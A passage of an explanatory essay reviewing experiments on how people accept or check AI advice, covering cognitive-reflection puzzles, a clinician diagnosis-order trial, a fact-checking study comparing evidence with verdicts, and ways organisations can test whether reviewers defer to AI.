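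In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without a chatbot got 46% of the puzzles right. Those with one got 71% right when it was set to be accurate and 31% when it was set to be wrong. They opened it on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half its answers were wrong.

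Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of constructing one's own. They propose that psychologists treat AI as a "System 3", a third kind of thinking that happens outside the brain and can bypass both intuition and deliberation.

People often adopted the chatbot's wrong answers, but the results don't show how much they thought first. These wrong answers were the ones that intuition suggests, and people without a chatbot got more than half the puzzles wrong, so some of those who "followed" the chatbot must already have had the same answer in mind. Others may have read the justification carefully and found it convincing. Shaw and Nave themselves say that deferring to a better system can be sensible, and participants had no reason to suspect that the researchers had rigged this one.

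In a second experiment, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy by 14 points for people working alone. Frequent users of the chatbot also did worse under the limit, but when the chatbot was right they still got 71% of the puzzles correct, compared with 33% for people without it. The limit had no reliable effect on how well people distinguished right advice from wrong, though one might expect it to make them less selective if people need deliberation to reject bad advice.

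The third experiment was meant to encourage deliberation. Half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they were right.

| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---:|---:|
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 88% | 92% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was wrong | 80% | 58% |
| Accuracy without the chatbot | 42% | 64% |
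| Accuracy when the chatbot was set to be wrong | 31% | 46% |

(The first two rows cover only puzzles on which people opened the chatbot.)

Unlike the slower designs in the meal task, pay and feedback reduced acceptance of wrong advice without reducing acceptance of right advice. People got better at choosing which answers to follow because the puzzles contain everything needed to check an answer. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, for example, they could do so by adding up the two prices.

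Faulty advice still lowered scores. With pay and feedback, people given a wrong chatbot scored 18 points below people with no chatbot, compared with a gap of 11 or 12 points without pay and feedback. Much of the improvement therefore came from people working harder on the puzzles themselves. The experiment always combined pay with feedback, so it can't show which of them mattered. Besides prompting people to think, feedback would also have taught them that the chatbot was often wrong.

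### Whether the clinician or the AI goes first

Deciding before seeing the advice is the easiest of these measures to adopt, and Everett and colleagues tested it on doctors. In their study, 70 American clinicians, nearly all in internal medicine, diagnosed up to six written cases based on real patients. The researchers randomly assigned them to see the AI's analysis first or to write their own before consulting the AI. In both groups, the AI could then summarize where its analysis and the clinician's agreed and disagreed, comment on each diagnosis, and discuss the case with the clinician. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

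Clinicians who saw the AI first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%. The difference was not significant (95% interval from about 2 points in favour of the clinician going first to 8 points in favour of the AI going first). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 9 points higher (p = .026).

This result seems to contradict the advice to decide first, but the AI was very good at these cases. It averaged 87% on its own, while the clinicians scored 75% before consulting it. When an AI is that much better than its reviewers, anything that makes them accept more of its advice will tend to raise their scores. Everett and colleagues suspect that the AI's analysis is more persuasive when it comes first. This would do harm on cases where the AI was wrong, but the trial had too few of those to measure the harm.

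The trial is also weaker evidence that the AI helped than it looks. The clinicians who consulted the AI second scored 75% on their first drafts and 82% after seeing its analysis. But they also had a second look at the case, and no group had a second look without the AI. After clinicians saw the AI's analysis, the most clinically important part of the score rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Clinicians who answered first pasted their diagnoses into the system along with the case, and these influenced the AI even though it had been instructed to disregard the clinician's view. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them and 3% of the time when it hadn't. A doctor may take the AI's agreement for independent confirmation when the AI is partly repeating the doctor's own answer. A system that asks reviewers to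 decide first should therefore record their answer but withhold it from the AI until the AI has finished its own analysis.

### Evidence or a verdict

All these designs eventually show the reviewer the AI's answer, but a design could instead withhold the answer and show only the material it was based on. In a fact-checking study at Google DeepMind, Jain and colleagues gave people the 280 sentences the AI was least certain about and tested what kind of help they should get. The AI searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 raters each, saw different parts of this output or none of it.

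Only showing raters the search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, clearly improved accuracy. These raters were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for raters without help. They did better than unassisted raters when the AI's hidden verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%).

Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were the most accurate when the AI was right, at 84% if they saw its confidence score too and 86% if they didn't. But both groups did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong, and the gains and losses cancelled out. This happened despite warnings in several places that the summary and evidence could be misleading. A verdict caused significant harm only when reasoning or a confidence score accompanied it. Showing raters one argument for "accurate" and one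 for "inaccurate" neither helped nor hurt.

Quotations give a rater something to check against, while reasoning and a verdict let the rater finish without checking. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on how people scrutinise AI answers, draws a similar distinction. It finds that features that make checking easier, such as links to sources, have more reliable effects, and suggests that explanations may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. It also distinguishes measures that direct people to particular risky content from general reminders that errors are possible.

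It is not settled whether showing raters evidence alone helps. Raters shown evidence did better than unassisted raters (p = .023), but Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with that baseline, so chance could have produced a result like this. In a later round with the same pool of raters, evidence no longer made a detectable difference. Jain and colleagues attribute this to practice, because unassisted raters had by then improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. The difference could also have disappeared because the initial benefit was partly luck.

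The evidence against showing verdicts is stronger. In the later round, raters who saw the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence score, were less accurate overall than raters who had no help (p = .004). As reviewers get better at a task, they gain less from an AI that is weak on the cases they handle, but it can still mislead them.

### What more thinking can repair

A reviewer who accepts a wrong output may have failed to check it, or may have been unable to. Measuring how well people do without AI on the cases it gets wrong helps distinguish the two. In the meal task, people without AI chose the right ingredient on 49% of the meals that the AI got wrong and made errors on the other 51%. People who saw the AI's suggestion at once were right on only 8% of these meals. The 41-point gap is roughly the share of these meals on which people could have avoided the error by judging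 the plate themselves. The slower designs closed nearly half of that gap.

Physicians working without AI correctly read only 24% of the chest X-rays that the AI got wrong, about the same as with its help. Solomon and colleagues interpret the low accuracy on these images as a sign that physicians trusted the AI too much, but acknowledge that the images may have been harder. The second explanation is enough to account for the result. These physicians would probably still have been wrong if they had been asked to wait 30 seconds or to commit to an answer first. They needed a further scan, the patient's history or a colleague who knew more.

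Some failures lie between intuitive and deliberative judgement. In the Berlin experiments, for example, some trainees looked at every reading without taking in what it showed. Having to write down each reading before seeing the aid's diagnosis might have helped them.

Reviewers who can't check an output should say so and pass it on, but AI advice seems to make this less likely. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy. The AI was nearly always wrong on the questions used, so the effect might differ with a more reliable AI. The cause is unknown. People may trust the AI, they may see less risk in committing to an answer when one is supplied, or a fluent answer may remove the doubt that would otherwise make them pause.

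An organisation can find out whether its reviewers miss AI errors because they defer to the AI or because they can't judge the cases themselves. It can mix cases the AI is known to have got wrong into their normal work and hide the AI's answer on half of them. If reviewers do well on the cases without the AI's answer but poorly on those with it, it is worth trying a step that makes them decide before they see the answer. If they do poorly on both, the money is better spent on sources, tests or a second expert.
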